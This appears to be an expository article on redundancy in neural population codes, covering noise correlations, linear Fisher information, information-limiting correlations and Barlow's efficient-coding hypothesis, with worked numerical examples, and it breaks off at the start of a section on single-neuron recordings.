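# Redundancy in neural population codes: how much of a brain's neuron count is independent capacity?

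## Neurons, noise and the information a population carries

A population code represents a quantity through the joint activity of many neurons. When an animal watches a moving pattern, thousands of cells in its visual cortex respond, each a little differently, and any part of the brain that uses the direction of motion has to recover it from many of these cells at once. Many of the cells respond to similar things, and their random fluctuations are partly correlated, so the information they carry overlaps. Neuroscientists call this overlap redundancy, and its size affects how well a neuron count measures capacity. If a million cells carry no more information than a thousand independent ones would, the count overstates capacity a thousandfold. If the overlap is slight or serves a useful function, the count may be a fair guide. Estimates of how large an artificial system must be to match a brain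 have the same uncertainty if they start from the number of neurons.

### From one neuron to many

A neuron in an animal's visual cortex usually fires a different number of spikes, the brief electrical impulses that neurons send, when the animal sees the same stimulus again. In *Information processing with population codes*, Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) write the response, here a spike count over a few hundred milliseconds, as the sum of an average that depends on the stimulus and a noise term that takes a new value at each presentation. The neuron's tuning curve, f(s), is the average response as a function of the stimulus. For a cell sensitive to direction of motion, the curve is typically bell-shaped, with its peak at the cell's preferred direction. Its slope, f'(s), is how quickly the average count changes with the stimulus. The slope is zero at the peak and steepest on the flanks, so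 a cell helps most in distinguishing two similar directions when both are some way from its preferred direction.

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, use "noise" to mean any variation in neural responses between trials with an identical stimulus, whether or not it is fundamentally random. Some of it may come from chance events in the cell's chemistry, and some from orderly brain activity unrelated to the stimulus.

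Pooling neurons should reduce error, as an invented example shows. Suppose that near some direction a neuron's average count rises by 2 spikes per degree, and that the count fluctuates with a standard deviation of 4 spikes. A count 4 above average could reflect a 2-degree shift in direction or only noise, so one trial from one cell fixes the direction to within about 2 degrees. Averaging four cells with the same tuning and independent noise reduces the fluctuation to 2 spikes and the error to 1 degree. With a hundred cells the error is 0.2 degrees, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of cells.

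Averaging the counts and dividing by the slope is a simple decoder, a rule that estimates the stimulus or the choice from recorded activity. The discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an animal or a decoder can detect at a fixed success rate, such as 75 per cent. Other things equal, halving the estimate's error halves the threshold.

### Signal correlation, noise correlation and shuffling

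The square-root law holds only if each cell's noise is independent of the other cells' noise. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definitions of signal and noise correlation. Signal correlation is the similarity between two neurons' tuning curves, and noise correlation is the correlation between their trial-to-trial fluctuations when the stimulus stays fixed. Two cells that both prefer upward motion have a high signal correlation, regardless of their noise. If they also receive input from the same noisy cell, or if both become more excitable whenever the animal is alert, they have a noise correlation as well.

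Only simultaneous recording reveals noise correlation, and the standard way to measure its effect is to compare the recorded data with a version from which the correlation has been removed. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes how to remove it by shuffling, which permutes the order of all the trials with one stimulus separately for each neuron, so that one cell's count from trial 7 may be paired with another's from trial 31. Shuffling removes the noise correlations but preserves each neuron's mean and variance. The shuffled population serves as a benchmark, though Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke point out that real wiring might never permit such an independent population.

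They also work through the simplest model of shared noise. N identical neurons either fire or stay silent, with probability p(A) when stimulus A appears and p(B) when B does, and every pair has noise correlation c. All the information then lies in the number of active cells. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared distance between the two average totals, measured in standard deviations:

SNR = N [p(A) − p(B)]² / ( [1 + (N − 1)c] p(1 − p) )

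Here p lies between p(A) and p(B). The square root of this ratio is d', the usual index of how well an observer can separate two stimuli. With c = 0, the ratio grows in proportion to N. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give 0.1 as a typical value of c for cortex and retina. With that value, and with both p and the difference in firing probability near 0.5, the ratio is about 9 for a hundred neurons and only about 10 for a thousand. If the neurons were independent, it would be 100 and 1,000. However, a cap like this on the ratio depends on a much more specific pattern of shared noise than the model suggests.

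### Linear Fisher information

Identical neurons are a special case. In a real population the slopes differ in size and often in sign, and each pair has its own noise correlation. Linear Fisher information handles all of this in one expression:

I = f'ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f'

f' is the column of all the neurons' slopes at the given stimulus, and Σ is the noise covariance matrix. Each diagonal entry of Σ is one neuron's variance, and each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of a pair of neurons, which equals their noise correlation times their two standard deviations. The superscript T turns the column of slopes into a row, so the product is a single number.

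The formula comes from finding the best linear decoder, which estimates a small change in the stimulus as a weighted sum of the neurons' departures from their averages. For the estimate to be right on average, the weights w must satisfy wᵀf' = 1. The variance of the estimate is wᵀΣw. It is smallest when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f', and the smallest variance is exactly 1/I. Information is high when a small change in the stimulus moves the population's average activity a long way in directions where the noise is small, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives noisy directions less weight. For a single neuron the formula reduces to f'²/σ², the squared slope over the variance. The cell with a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 therefore has 4/16 = 0.25 per square degree, and the square root of 1/0.25 recovers the error of 2 degrees.

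Experimenters estimate these quantities from spike counts. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex* does so for binocular disparity, the small offset between the two eyes' images that signals depth. It computes the slopes by dividing the difference in average counts between two disparities by the difference in disparity. It also averages the covariance matrices for the two disparities and corrects for bias. The result is in units of one over degrees squared.

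*Understanding multivariate brain activity* explains that full Fisher information sets the smallest variance any unbiased decoder can reach. Linear Fisher information sets the limit only for linear decoders, and a nonlinear decoder may do better. The linear version is convenient because the information in two populations adds when their noise is uncorrelated with each other, a property that Kafashan and colleagues (2021) use in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*. For two stimuli a small distance Δs apart, the best linear decoder achieves d' = Δs√I, where I is the linear Fisher information, so quadrupling the information halves the discrimination threshold.

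### Two neurons, worked through

Take two of the neurons above, each with a standard deviation of 4 spikes and a slope of 2 spikes per degree in size, and let c be their noise correlation. For two neurons with equal variance σ² the formula becomes

I = (f₁'² + f₂'² − 2c f₁'f₂') / (σ²(1 − c²))

Without noise correlation, the information is 0.50, twice that of one cell, and the error is 1.41 degrees, whatever the signs of the slopes.

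If c is 0.5 and both slopes are positive, the best decoder adds the two counts. Their sum rises by 4 spikes per degree, but shared fluctuations move it just as a change in direction would, and its variance rises from 32 to 48. The information falls to 16/48, or 0.33. With the same c but slopes of opposite sign, the best decoder subtracts one count from the other. The difference still changes by 4 spikes per degree, but the shared fluctuations cancel out, so the variance falls from 32 to 16. The information is then 1.00, double the value for independent neurons.

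| Noise correlation | Slopes of the same sign | Slopes of opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (error 1.41°) | 0.50 (error 1.41°) |
| 0.1 | 0.45 (error 1.48°) | 0.56 (error 1.34°) |
| 0.5 | 0.33 (error 1.73°) | 1.00 (error 1.00°) |

Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, prove a general version of the sign rule for populations of any size and any mix of tuning curves. If signal and noise correlations have opposite signs in every pair of neurons, linear Fisher information is higher than in the same population with independent noise. Signal correlation here depends only on the slopes of the two tuning curves at the stimulus in question, not on the whole curves. If the signs match instead, noise correlations are certain to reduce information only while they are very small.

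An example with unequal slopes shows why. If the two neurons have slopes of 2 and 0.5, both positive, and a noise correlation of 0.8, the information is 0.46, against 0.27 for independent noise, even though this pair breaks the sign rule. The second cell hardly responds to the stimulus, but it shares most of the first cell's noise, so a decoder can use it to estimate that noise and subtract it. Even a cell with a slope of zero can help. Pairing it with a cell of slope 2 at a noise correlation of c = 0.5 raises the information from 0.25 to 0.33. Testing neurons one at a time would wrongly identify the zero-slope cell as superfluous.

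### Redundancy and synergy, in bits and in Fisher terms

A population of neurons is redundant to the extent that its neurons carry less information together than the sum of what each carries alone. It is synergistic if they carry more. Estimates of redundancy and synergy depend on the measure chosen.

The older choice is Shannon's mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the stimulus that comes from observing the response. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair yes-or-no question. For two neurons,

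redundancy = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂) − I(S; R₁, R₂)

where S is the stimulus and R₁ and R₂ are the responses. A negative result means synergy. Two noiseless cells that both fire for stimulus A and stay silent for B carry 1 bit each and 1 bit together, so their redundancy is 1 bit. Compare a pair in which A makes both cells fire or both stay silent, with equal chance, while B makes exactly one of them fire. Each cell alone fires half the time whichever stimulus appears, and carries nothing. Together they identify the stimulus every time, a synergy of 1 bit.

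For larger groups, the same logic applies to the curve of information against population size. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* treats slower-than-linear growth as redundancy and faster-than-linear growth as synergy. Its recordings from a whisker relay in the thalamus showed roughly linear growth. However, the subtraction gives only the net of redundancy and synergy, and a pair of neurons may have both. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* therefore measures the two separately for pairs of neurons in mice running a maze. Shared tuning to another variable, or mutual excitation, can produce high redundancy, while dissimilar tuning or mutual inhibition can produce high synergy.

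In terms of Fisher information, redundancy is the shuffled information minus the actual information. The same-sign pair above, with c = 0.5, has a redundancy of 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17 per square degree, and the opposite-sign pair has a synergy of 0.50. *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding* reports recordings from area V4 of the macaque visual cortex. Late in the animals' training, shuffling raised the Fisher information about contrast in every population of more than three recording channels, so the noise correlations were reducing the information in those populations.

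The two measures disagree about neurons with similar tuning and no shared noise. Suppose a cell fires on 80 per cent of trials with stimulus A and on 20 per cent with B, and the two stimuli are equally likely. The cell carries 0.28 bits. Two such cells with independent noise carry 0.46 bits together, less than the 0.56 bits they carry separately, so they are redundant by about 0.1 bits. Shuffling changes nothing, because there is no noise correlation to remove, and the Fisher measure of redundancy would be zero for a similar pair. The gap grows with the number of cells. The separate information of a hundred such cells adds up to 28 bits, but together they can carry at most 1 bit, because the stimulus is either A or B. Nearly all of this apparent redundancy arises because the cells only have to distinguish two stimuli. Fisher information has no such ceiling. A hundred independent cells have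 a hundred times as much of it as one cell, and they support finer discriminations.

Linear Fisher information misses stimulus information carried only by correlations between neurons. In the synergistic pair that fires together for A and apart for B, neither cell's average response changes with the stimulus, so a linear decoder cannot distinguish A from B, whether or not the responses are shuffled. Linear Fisher information and the synergy calculated from it are both zero, although the pair carries a full bit of Shannon information. Fisher information also describes only small changes around one stimulus value, while mutual information averages over a whole set of stimuli, in which the same two neurons may have slopes of the same sign in one region and opposite signs in another. A claim that a population is "redundant" therefore needs to specify the measure used.

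### The efficient-coding proposal and its revision

Interest in neural redundancy began with the redundancy of sensory input. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, and most things stay where they were a moment ago, so much of what reaches the senses is predictable. Barlow (1961) proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* that sensory relays, where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, recode those signals to remove redundancy while losing little information. This became known as the efficient-coding hypothesis.

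He defined redundancy as a property of a channel, equal to one minus the ratio of the information it actually carries to the most it could carry. He treated nerve fibres as noiseless and each impulse as simply present or absent, assumptions he called oversimple. Under these assumptions, a relay with a fixed number of fibres reduces redundancy by using fewer impulses. Two fibres can carry four different messages, and the reversible code that uses the fewest impulses assigns silence to the most common message and an impulse in both fibres to the rarest, so unusual events stand out. Because the scheme leaves out noise, it does not cover noise correlations, and its "redundancy" is a different quantity from shuffled minus actual information.

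In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew a large part of the proposal he had made forty years earlier. He still considered statistical regularities important, but he gave up the emphasis on compression and concluded that economizing on the number of neurons "is a bad idea". One reason was anatomical. The two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone, the first cortical stage of vision, has probably about a billion neurons. Later stages cannot create information about the scene, so if the cortex has greater capacity, redundancy in the channel sense must rise along the pathway. Barlow had once hoped to avoid this conclusion by supposing that most cortical cells are almost always silent, but he found no convincing evidence that they are.

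His other reason was that the brain has to learn from the information. Learning requires estimates of how often things happen, and a compressed code makes counting hard because each neuron is active for many different inputs, so no single neuron's activity shows how often any one input occurs. In a simple model, counting R different inputs reliably took about R elements, whereas log₂R are enough to give each input a distinct pattern. For a thousand inputs, that is roughly a thousand elements rather than ten. On this account, the other 990 are unnecessary for transmitting the message but needed for learning from it.

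The 500-fold expansion from optic nerve to cortex is thus good evidence against a compressed cortical code. It is poor evidence about how many cortical neurons are surplus, because Barlow compared channel capacities, not what the extra cells compute.

### Three questions under one word

Much of the confusion about redundant neurons comes from treating three questions as one: how precisely a population encodes one variable, how many variables it encodes, and how many of its neurons an animal could lose without performing worse.

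Linear Fisher information and discrimination thresholds measure precision, and the number of neurons needed to reach a given precision can be very small. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* estimates that pooling about 75 reliable neurons from the mouse's primary visual cortex would match the animal's performance at telling orientations apart. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly one million neurons in that area of each hemisphere. The estimate ignores noise correlations, which could raise the number, and it applies to only one judgment about one variable.

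How many variables a population encodes is a separate question from how precisely it encodes each one. If a thousand neurons were split into a hundred groups of ten, with each group encoding a different feature of the scene, only ten cells would be informative in a test of any one feature, but every cell would be informative in one of the hundred tests. The review by Panzeri and colleagues describes something close to the single-test result, in which a small subset of the recorded neurons carries essentially all the information in the recorded population in a given context. A different subset may carry the information in another context. Measures of dimensionality such as the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which activity varies, are relevant to how many variables a population encodes, but they can be high even when it encodes each variable crudely.

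Neither quantity determines how many neurons could be removed. *Clustering of Neural Activity* reports that about 60 ganglion cells, the cells that feed the optic nerve, cover each point of the visual field in the salamander's retina, with an estimated tenfold redundancy across the population. It also argues that this overlap lets the population correct errors, so the estimate doesn't imply that nine cells in ten are expendable. A retina reduced to the minimum number of cells might work as well when noise is low but fail when noise is high.

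The damage from losing cells also depends on whether the decoder can readjust. If one cell in the same-sign pair with a noise correlation of 0.5 is silenced, a decoder that keeps averaging both counts with its old weights registers only half of any change in direction. A decoder with weights refitted to the surviving cell has an error of 2 degrees, compared with 1.73 before the loss.

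## Theory: how shared noise can cap information

The cap on a population of identical neurons, in which every pair has the same noise correlation c, is the easiest to derive. Each neuron's noise, with variance σ², behaves as the sum of two parts. One part is identical in all the neurons and has variance cσ². The other is private to each neuron and has variance (1 − c)σ². Averaging N neurons divides the private variance by N and leaves the shared variance as it was:

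variance of the average = cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/N = (σ²/N) [1 + (N − 1)c]

N independent neurons would give an average with variance σ²/N, so the correlated population is worth only

N / [1 + (N − 1)c]

independent neurons, a number that never exceeds 1/c. With c = 0.1, 81 neurons are already worth 9 of the possible 10, and the hundred-and-first adds less than 1 per cent of what an independent neuron would.

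*The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) describes how this formula was applied to area MT, a motion-sensitive region of the monkey's visual cortex. Estimates of c there ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, which led researchers to suggest that coding accuracy stops improving beyond about 100 neurons. If so, nearly all the neurons in such an area would be surplus for measuring any one variable.

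### Why uniform correlation rarely caps anything

The derivation assumes a decoder that takes a plain average. Abbott and Dayan's counterexample is a decoder that adds the counts of half the neurons, subtracts the counts of the other half and divides by N. The shared noise cancels, and the variance of the result is σ²(1 − c)/N, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Subtraction helps only if some of the signal survives it, so the neurons' slopes have to differ. Rearranged, Abbott and Dayan's expression for the Fisher information under uniform correlation makes the condition explicit:

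I = (N/σ²) [ m²/(1 + (N − 1)c) + v/(1 − c) ]

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the neurons' slopes. The first term is the information that averaging recovers, and it levels off at m²/(cσ²). The second term grows in proportion to N for any c below 1.

Even modest variation in the slopes removes the cap. Suppose the slopes average 2 spikes per degree with a standard deviation of 0.5 across neurons, each neuron's noise has a standard deviation of 4 spikes, and c is 0.1. The first term never exceeds 2.5 per square degree, which corresponds to an error of 0.63 degrees. The second term reaches 2.5 at 144 neurons and about 17 at a thousand. The total at a thousand neurons is about 20, compared with 266 for independent noise, so the population is still very redundant.

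The second term also rises with c. A drop in noise correlations, which experimenters sometimes see when an animal pays attention, therefore does not by itself show that a population carries more information.

Abbott and Dayan found that information also grows linearly with the number of neurons in two other noise models. In one, the noise scales with the firing rate. In the other, the neurons form an ordered array, and the correlation between two neurons falls by a factor ρ with each step between them. Correlation lowers the information in this array, but the growth is still linear unless ρ approaches 1 as neurons are added.

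Yoon and Sompolinsky, in *The Effect of Correlations on the Fisher Information of Population Codes*, replied that this exception is the biologically relevant case. If the noise correlation between two cells depends on the difference between their preferred directions, doubling the number of cells also doubles the number that each cell shares noise with. Their model had tuning curves of identical shape, with peaks evenly spaced around the circle. Noise correlations started at 0.5 for the closest cells and fell off exponentially with the difference in preferred direction. With a decay constant of 0.1 or 1 radian, information levelled off at about 100 neurons.

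This is because a decoder has to subtract cells' responses from one another to remove shared noise. If only similarly tuned cells share much noise, the subtraction loses more in signal than it gains by removing noise. Under uniform correlation, cells with quite different tuning share the same noise, so subtracting their responses removes little signal. Sompolinsky, Yoon and colleagues (2001) estimated the model's parameters from cortical recordings and predicted that a local population coding for an angle contains about 100 effective degrees of freedom, or fewer.

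However, that prediction assumes tuning curves of identical shape, and real ones differ in height and width even among cells with the same preferred direction. As the earlier pair with slopes of 2 and 0.5 showed, subtracting one such cell from another can remove shared noise and still leave some signal. In Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke's general version, varied tuning makes the best decoder's weights change sharply from one neuron to the next, while the noise covariance changes smoothly across the population. The shared noise therefore mostly cancels in the weighted sum, and information again grows in proportion to N. *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* (Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues, 2013) describes how theoretical work first found that correlations limit information and then that neuronal diversity can overcome this limit.

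### The pattern that no decoder can remove

For a cap to survive varied tuning, the shared noise has to imitate a change in the stimulus. A theory published in 2014 works out what this requires. Suppose that when the animal sees direction s, the whole population responds as it would to direction s + δ, where δ is a random error that takes a new value on each trial and has mean zero and variance ε. For small δ, each neuron's count shifts by its own slope times δ. The covariance of neurons i and j therefore gains an extra εfᵢ'fⱼ', and the full covariance matrix becomes

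Σ = Σ₀ + ε f'f'ᵀ

with Σ₀ standing for all the other noise. Neuroscientists call the added term information-limiting correlations, or differential correlations, because it is proportional to the product of the tuning curves' derivatives.

For any linear decoder that is right on average, wᵀf' = 1, so the variance of its estimate is

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀf')² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

The weights affect only the first term. Its smallest possible value is 1/I₀, where I₀ is the information the population would carry if Σ₀ were the only noise. Hence 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, or

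I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, I never exceeds 1/ε. The condition wᵀf' = 1 makes the estimate follow a real change in direction, and it also makes the estimate follow the false change δ in full. Subtracting some cells' responses from others' cannot remove this noise, because each cell's share of it is proportional to the cell's slope, so any weighting that cancels the noise also cancels the signal. The identical neurons at the start of the section are a special case with ε = cσ²/m².

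Other patterns of shared noise leave an escape. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, split the noise into uncorrelated components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If component i has variance λᵢ and lies at an angle θᵢ to f', then

I = |f'|² (cos²θ₁/λ₁ + cos²θ₂/λ₂ + …)

In a growing random sample of neurons, |f'|² increases in proportion to N. A component that keeps a fixed share of the signal therefore contributes a bounded amount of information only if its variance also increases in proportion to N. The total variance grows no faster than N, so only the noisiest few components can meet this condition. Information levels off only if nearly all of f' lies along these components and the remainder shrinks fast enough as neurons are added. Uniform correlation has one such component, in which all the counts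 rise and fall together. When slopes vary across neurons, a fixed fraction of f' lies outside that component, so information keeps growing.

The original proof that only differential correlations can limit information covered particular kinds of covariance matrix. Moosavi and colleagues prove it for any fixed population that an experimenter samples in larger and larger subsets. If information keeps rising towards a limit I∞ without reaching it, the noise must contain the term εf'f'ᵀ with ε = 1/I∞. This is because every unbiased decoder has a variance of at least 1/I, which is more than 1/I∞ at any finite size. Subtracting ε from the variance therefore leaves a positive number, so Σ − εf'f'ᵀ is still a possible noise covariance. The proof does not extend to populations that are not samples of a fixed whole. Where new neurons are born, for example, information could approach its limit from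 above without any differential correlations.

This result means that information in sampled populations is capped if and only if differential correlations are present. Identifying the physical cause requires other evidence.

Information can also keep growing without a cap, but ever more slowly. Moosavi and colleagues analyse the case in which the variance of the i-th largest noise component is proportional to N/i^(1+α), where N is the number of neurons, and each component's share of the signal, cos²θᵢ, is proportional to its variance raised to a power γ. A cap exists only if γ exceeds (2 + α)/(1 + α), which is about 1.83 when α is 0.2. If γ is 1.4 at the same α, information grows roughly as the square root of N, so a hundredfold increase in neurons gives about eleven times the information. Over the range of population sizes in one recording, this curve can look much like one that is about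 to level off.

### A hard limit with correlations near 0.01

The noise that caps information can be very weak in any one pair of cells. Suppose each neuron alone provides information of 0.01 per square degree, as a cell does with a slope of 0.4 spikes per degree and private noise with a standard deviation of 4 spikes. Then I₀ = 0.01N for N neurons, but if they also share a jitter with ε = 1 square degree, their information can never exceed 1 per square degree.

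| Neurons | Information without the jitter (per square degree) | Information with the jitter (per square degree) | Error with the jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3.32° |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.41° |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 1.05° |
| 1,900 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 1.03° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00° |

The population reaches half its maximum information at 100 neurons and 95 per cent at 1,900. Adding another 8,100 neurons reduces the error by about 2 per cent.

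The jitter adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 to the covariance of two cells whose slopes have the same sign. Each cell's variance is 16.16, so the pair's noise correlation is 0.0099, or −0.0099 if the slopes have opposite signs. If half the population has positive slopes and half negative, the average correlation over all pairs is almost exactly zero, and the cap on information is the same.

It is just as easy to mistake a population without an information limit for one that has a limit. Suppose the balanced population has no jitter, but every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1. The shared noise moves all the counts in the same direction, while a change in the stimulus raises half of them and lowers the other half. Information therefore grows as 0.01N/0.9, slightly faster than with independent noise. An experimenter who compared the average correlations of the two populations would wrongly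 conclude that this one was limited.

The limiting component is too small to detect in individual pairs of neurons with ordinary amounts of data. A correlation estimated from T trials has a standard error of about 1/√T, so even 10,000 presentations of one stimulus would give an error of about 0.01, as large as the component itself. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error, but *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* points out that the limiting component is usually much smaller than other correlations that do not limit information. Experimenters instead measure how information grows with the number of neurons.

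### Where limiting noise comes from

When thousands of cells inherit noise from the same input, it is almost unavoidable that the noise lines up exactly with their slopes. Suppose a single noisy input cell drives a thousand cortical cells through connections of different strengths. A cortical cell with a strong connection receives more of the input's signal and proportionally more of its noise, so its slope and its share of the inherited noise match automatically. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* applies this reasoning to the cortex, whose neurons receive their input from a smaller population and must take on that population's noise along with its signal. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget's *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* (2015) concludes that noise at the sensory periphery could strongly affect cortical representations in widely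 studied discrimination tasks.

With many input cells, not every fluctuation looks like a change in the stimulus, but the input still limits how much information the cortex can carry about the stimulus. Any estimate computed from cortical activity is indirectly computed from the input, so it cannot be better than the best possible estimate from the input. This rule, the data-processing inequality, holds for mutual information and for full Fisher information. Linear Fisher information can rise from one stage to the next, because a nonlinear stage may turn stimulus-dependent variances or correlations into changes in average counts. It still cannot exceed the full Fisher information in the input.

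By this rule, the primary visual cortex cannot estimate direction in a scene more precisely than the signals from the optic nerve allow, however many neurons it has. For this one purpose, the expansion that troubled Barlow must therefore involve redundancy in the cortex. The rule does not establish where the limit lies, and the optic nerve might supply far more precision than any task needs.

Some evidence suggests that noise already aligns with the signal in the retina, the first stage of visual processing. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* reports that, in a model of retinal responses, the stimulus change that is easiest to detect nearly coincides with the direction in which the responses are noisiest. Shuffling the trials made stimuli easier to discriminate at every population size, so the correlations harm discrimination in the model retina. This doesn't establish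 that they cap information, because shuffling can also help when there is no cap, as it did for the thousand neurons with varied slopes.

A second source is poor computation. In the previous section, the best weights gave an error of 1.47 degrees for a pair of cells with slopes of 2 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8. If a circuit instead adds the two counts and passes on the sum, the error is 3.04 degrees. Later neurons that receive only this sum inherit its error, and adding more of them cannot reduce it. Learning could in principle repair this loss by adjusting the connections that form the sum, but it could not remove noise in the eye.

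Drift is a third source, and it doesn't require faulty input. In a bump attractor network, neurons form a ring in which near neighbours excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other. This sustains a localized hump of activity, whose position can store an angle after the stimulus has gone. No position is more stable than another, so noise moves the hump round the ring, and each displacement changes the activity exactly as a different angle would have. For a random walk, ε increases in proportion to the time elapsed.

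Ma, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Organization of Nonlinearly Coupled Neural Fluctuations into Synergistic Population Codes*, found that related correlations can arise in such a network without any drift. When they raised the uniform external drive past a certain level, cells on opposite flanks of the hump became negatively correlated, cells on the same flank became positively correlated, and the information in the network dropped abruptly. These correlations have the same signs as the product of the slopes. Feedback from later brain areas is another possible source of shared noise.

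### Objections from mutual information

Fisher information measures how well a population code distinguishes nearly identical stimuli, so a cap on it need not limit coarse distinctions much. With ε at 1 square degree and Gaussian errors, a decoder would confuse two directions 20 degrees apart about once in 10²³ trials.

The number of possible stimuli also caps mutual information, whether or not neurons share noise. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated how much neurons in the mouse's visual cortex reveal about which of 32 gratings the animal is viewing. Treating the neurons' noise as independent, they estimated that 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty and that 613 brought the information within 1 per cent of its 5-bit maximum. The remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially with population size because there are only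 32 possible gratings.

Levelling-off caused by the limited number of stimuli could easily be mistaken for levelling-off caused by limiting noise. If the 32 stimuli were directions spaced evenly round the circle, they would be 11.25 degrees apart, and a population with an error floor of 1 degree would almost never confuse them. Its mutual information would approach 5 bits with or without limiting noise. If the direction could take any value, the same floor would limit mutual information to about 6.4 bits. Only a test that requires finer distinctions than the floor permits can reveal this limit.

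A more direct challenge comes from Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*. For two neurons with noise correlation ρₙ and signal correlation ρₛ, they derive an approximate change in mutual information relative to independent noise:

ΔI ≈ (a/2) ρₙ (ρₙ − βρₛ)

where a is positive and β is at most 1. With β = 1 and a signal correlation of 0.3, a noise correlation of 0.2 costs information and one of 0.4 adds some. The comparison keeps each cell's total noise fixed, so a stronger correlation means that private noise has become shared noise, which a decoder can partly cancel. Mahuas and colleagues tried the same calculation with information-limiting correlations. Fisher information always fell as these grew stronger, but mutual information rose once they were strong enough.

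Mahuas and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. As the stimulus changes, the average counts of two cells follow a curved path. Large fluctuations along a straight line leave that path, so a decoder can recognize them as noise. It cannot do this with inherited jitter. If the population responds as it would to s + δ, its activity moves along the curved path, and the decoder cannot recover δ however much private noise is reduced. The data-processing inequality then limits mutual information as well. Their result is good evidence that noise correlations can help at a given population size, but it does not remove the ceiling that a noisy input imposes as neurons are added.

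### High-fidelity codes and nonlinear decoders

Some patterns of correlation do far more than cancel a little noise. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2013), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, modelled two equal pools of neurons, one firing more to a target and the other more to a distracter. Each neuron fires with probability p for its preferred stimulus and q for the other. In the symmetric case, where p = 1 − q, the rate of discrimination errors falls exponentially with N(p − q)²/Δ, where

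Δ = p(1 − p) [2(1 − c₁₁) + N(c₁₁ − c₁₂)]

Here c₁₁ is the noise correlation within a pool and c₁₂ is the correlation between pools. If c₁₂ exceeds c₁₁ by a small amount, Δ approaches zero and errors nearly disappear. With fewer than a hundred neurons and correlations of 0.01 to 0.03, the error rate fell by a factor of more than 10²⁰ compared with independent neurons. The effect did not require identical cells, and random variation in firing rates and correlations reduced errors further in every simulated population.

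The formula also gives the cap, because if c₁₁ exceeds c₁₂ by any fixed amount, Δ grows in proportion to N and the ratio N(p − q)²/Δ levels off. Cells within a pool have slopes of the same sign, so an excess of correlation within pools is a differential correlation. A real population's regime thus depends on a difference of perhaps 0.01 between two averages. Noise correlations are commonly stronger between cells with similar tuning, which favours the capped regime. This makes the extreme benefits seem less likely in the cortex but doesn't rule them out for particular groups of cells.

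Another possible way past a linear limit is to use a nonlinear decoder, which can also draw on variances and correlations that depend on the stimulus. *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations* (Shamir and Sompolinsky, 2001) showed that the information in these second-order statistics grows linearly with population size even when long-range correlations suppress the information in the average responses. Most of the second-order information came from how single neurons' variances changed with the stimulus, and a readout that multiplies pairs of responses could extract it. N neurons give on the order of N² such products and N³ triple products, so there seems to be no limit to the further statistics a decoder could use.

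*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out a weakness in this argument: models in which nonlinear information grows with N leave out the smaller sensory population that feeds the large cortical one. Once the model includes that input, the many statistics become redundant with one another. Inherited jitter shifts the averages, variances and correlations to the values they would have for s + δ, so a decoder that uses every statistic still recovers s + δ. The input therefore sets the ceiling for both linear and nonlinear decoders, although a nonlinear decoder may need fewer neurons to approach it or may recover information that a linear one misses.

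### A cap for each variable

Every quantity in this argument refers to one variable, because f' is the set of slopes with respect to that variable. Contrast has a different set of slopes from direction. If the products of the two sets sum to zero across the population, jitter in direction adds nothing to the error in contrast. Mahuas and colleagues extend this to many variables with a model in which neurons tile an image and share noise with their neighbours. When noise correlations decay over about two cell spacings, they impair the encoding of broad features but improve it for patterns that repeat within about seven spacings.

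In the worked example, losing half of the 1,900 neurons would raise the error in direction from 1.03 to 1.05 degrees, provided the decoder adjusted its weights. If those neurons also encoded contrast, with no limiting noise for contrast, the same loss would raise the error in contrast by about 40 per cent.

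## Recordings from pairs and small groups of neurons

Most early recordings from the cortex captured one neuron at a time, or two on the same electrode. Experimenters could compare a single neuron's responses with the animal's behaviour, or with those of a neighbouring neuron, and had to infer the rest of the population's activity from that. In area MT of the monkey, they were puzzled to find that one neuron's responses distinguished directions of motion almost as well as the monkey did.

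### Single neurons that match the monkey

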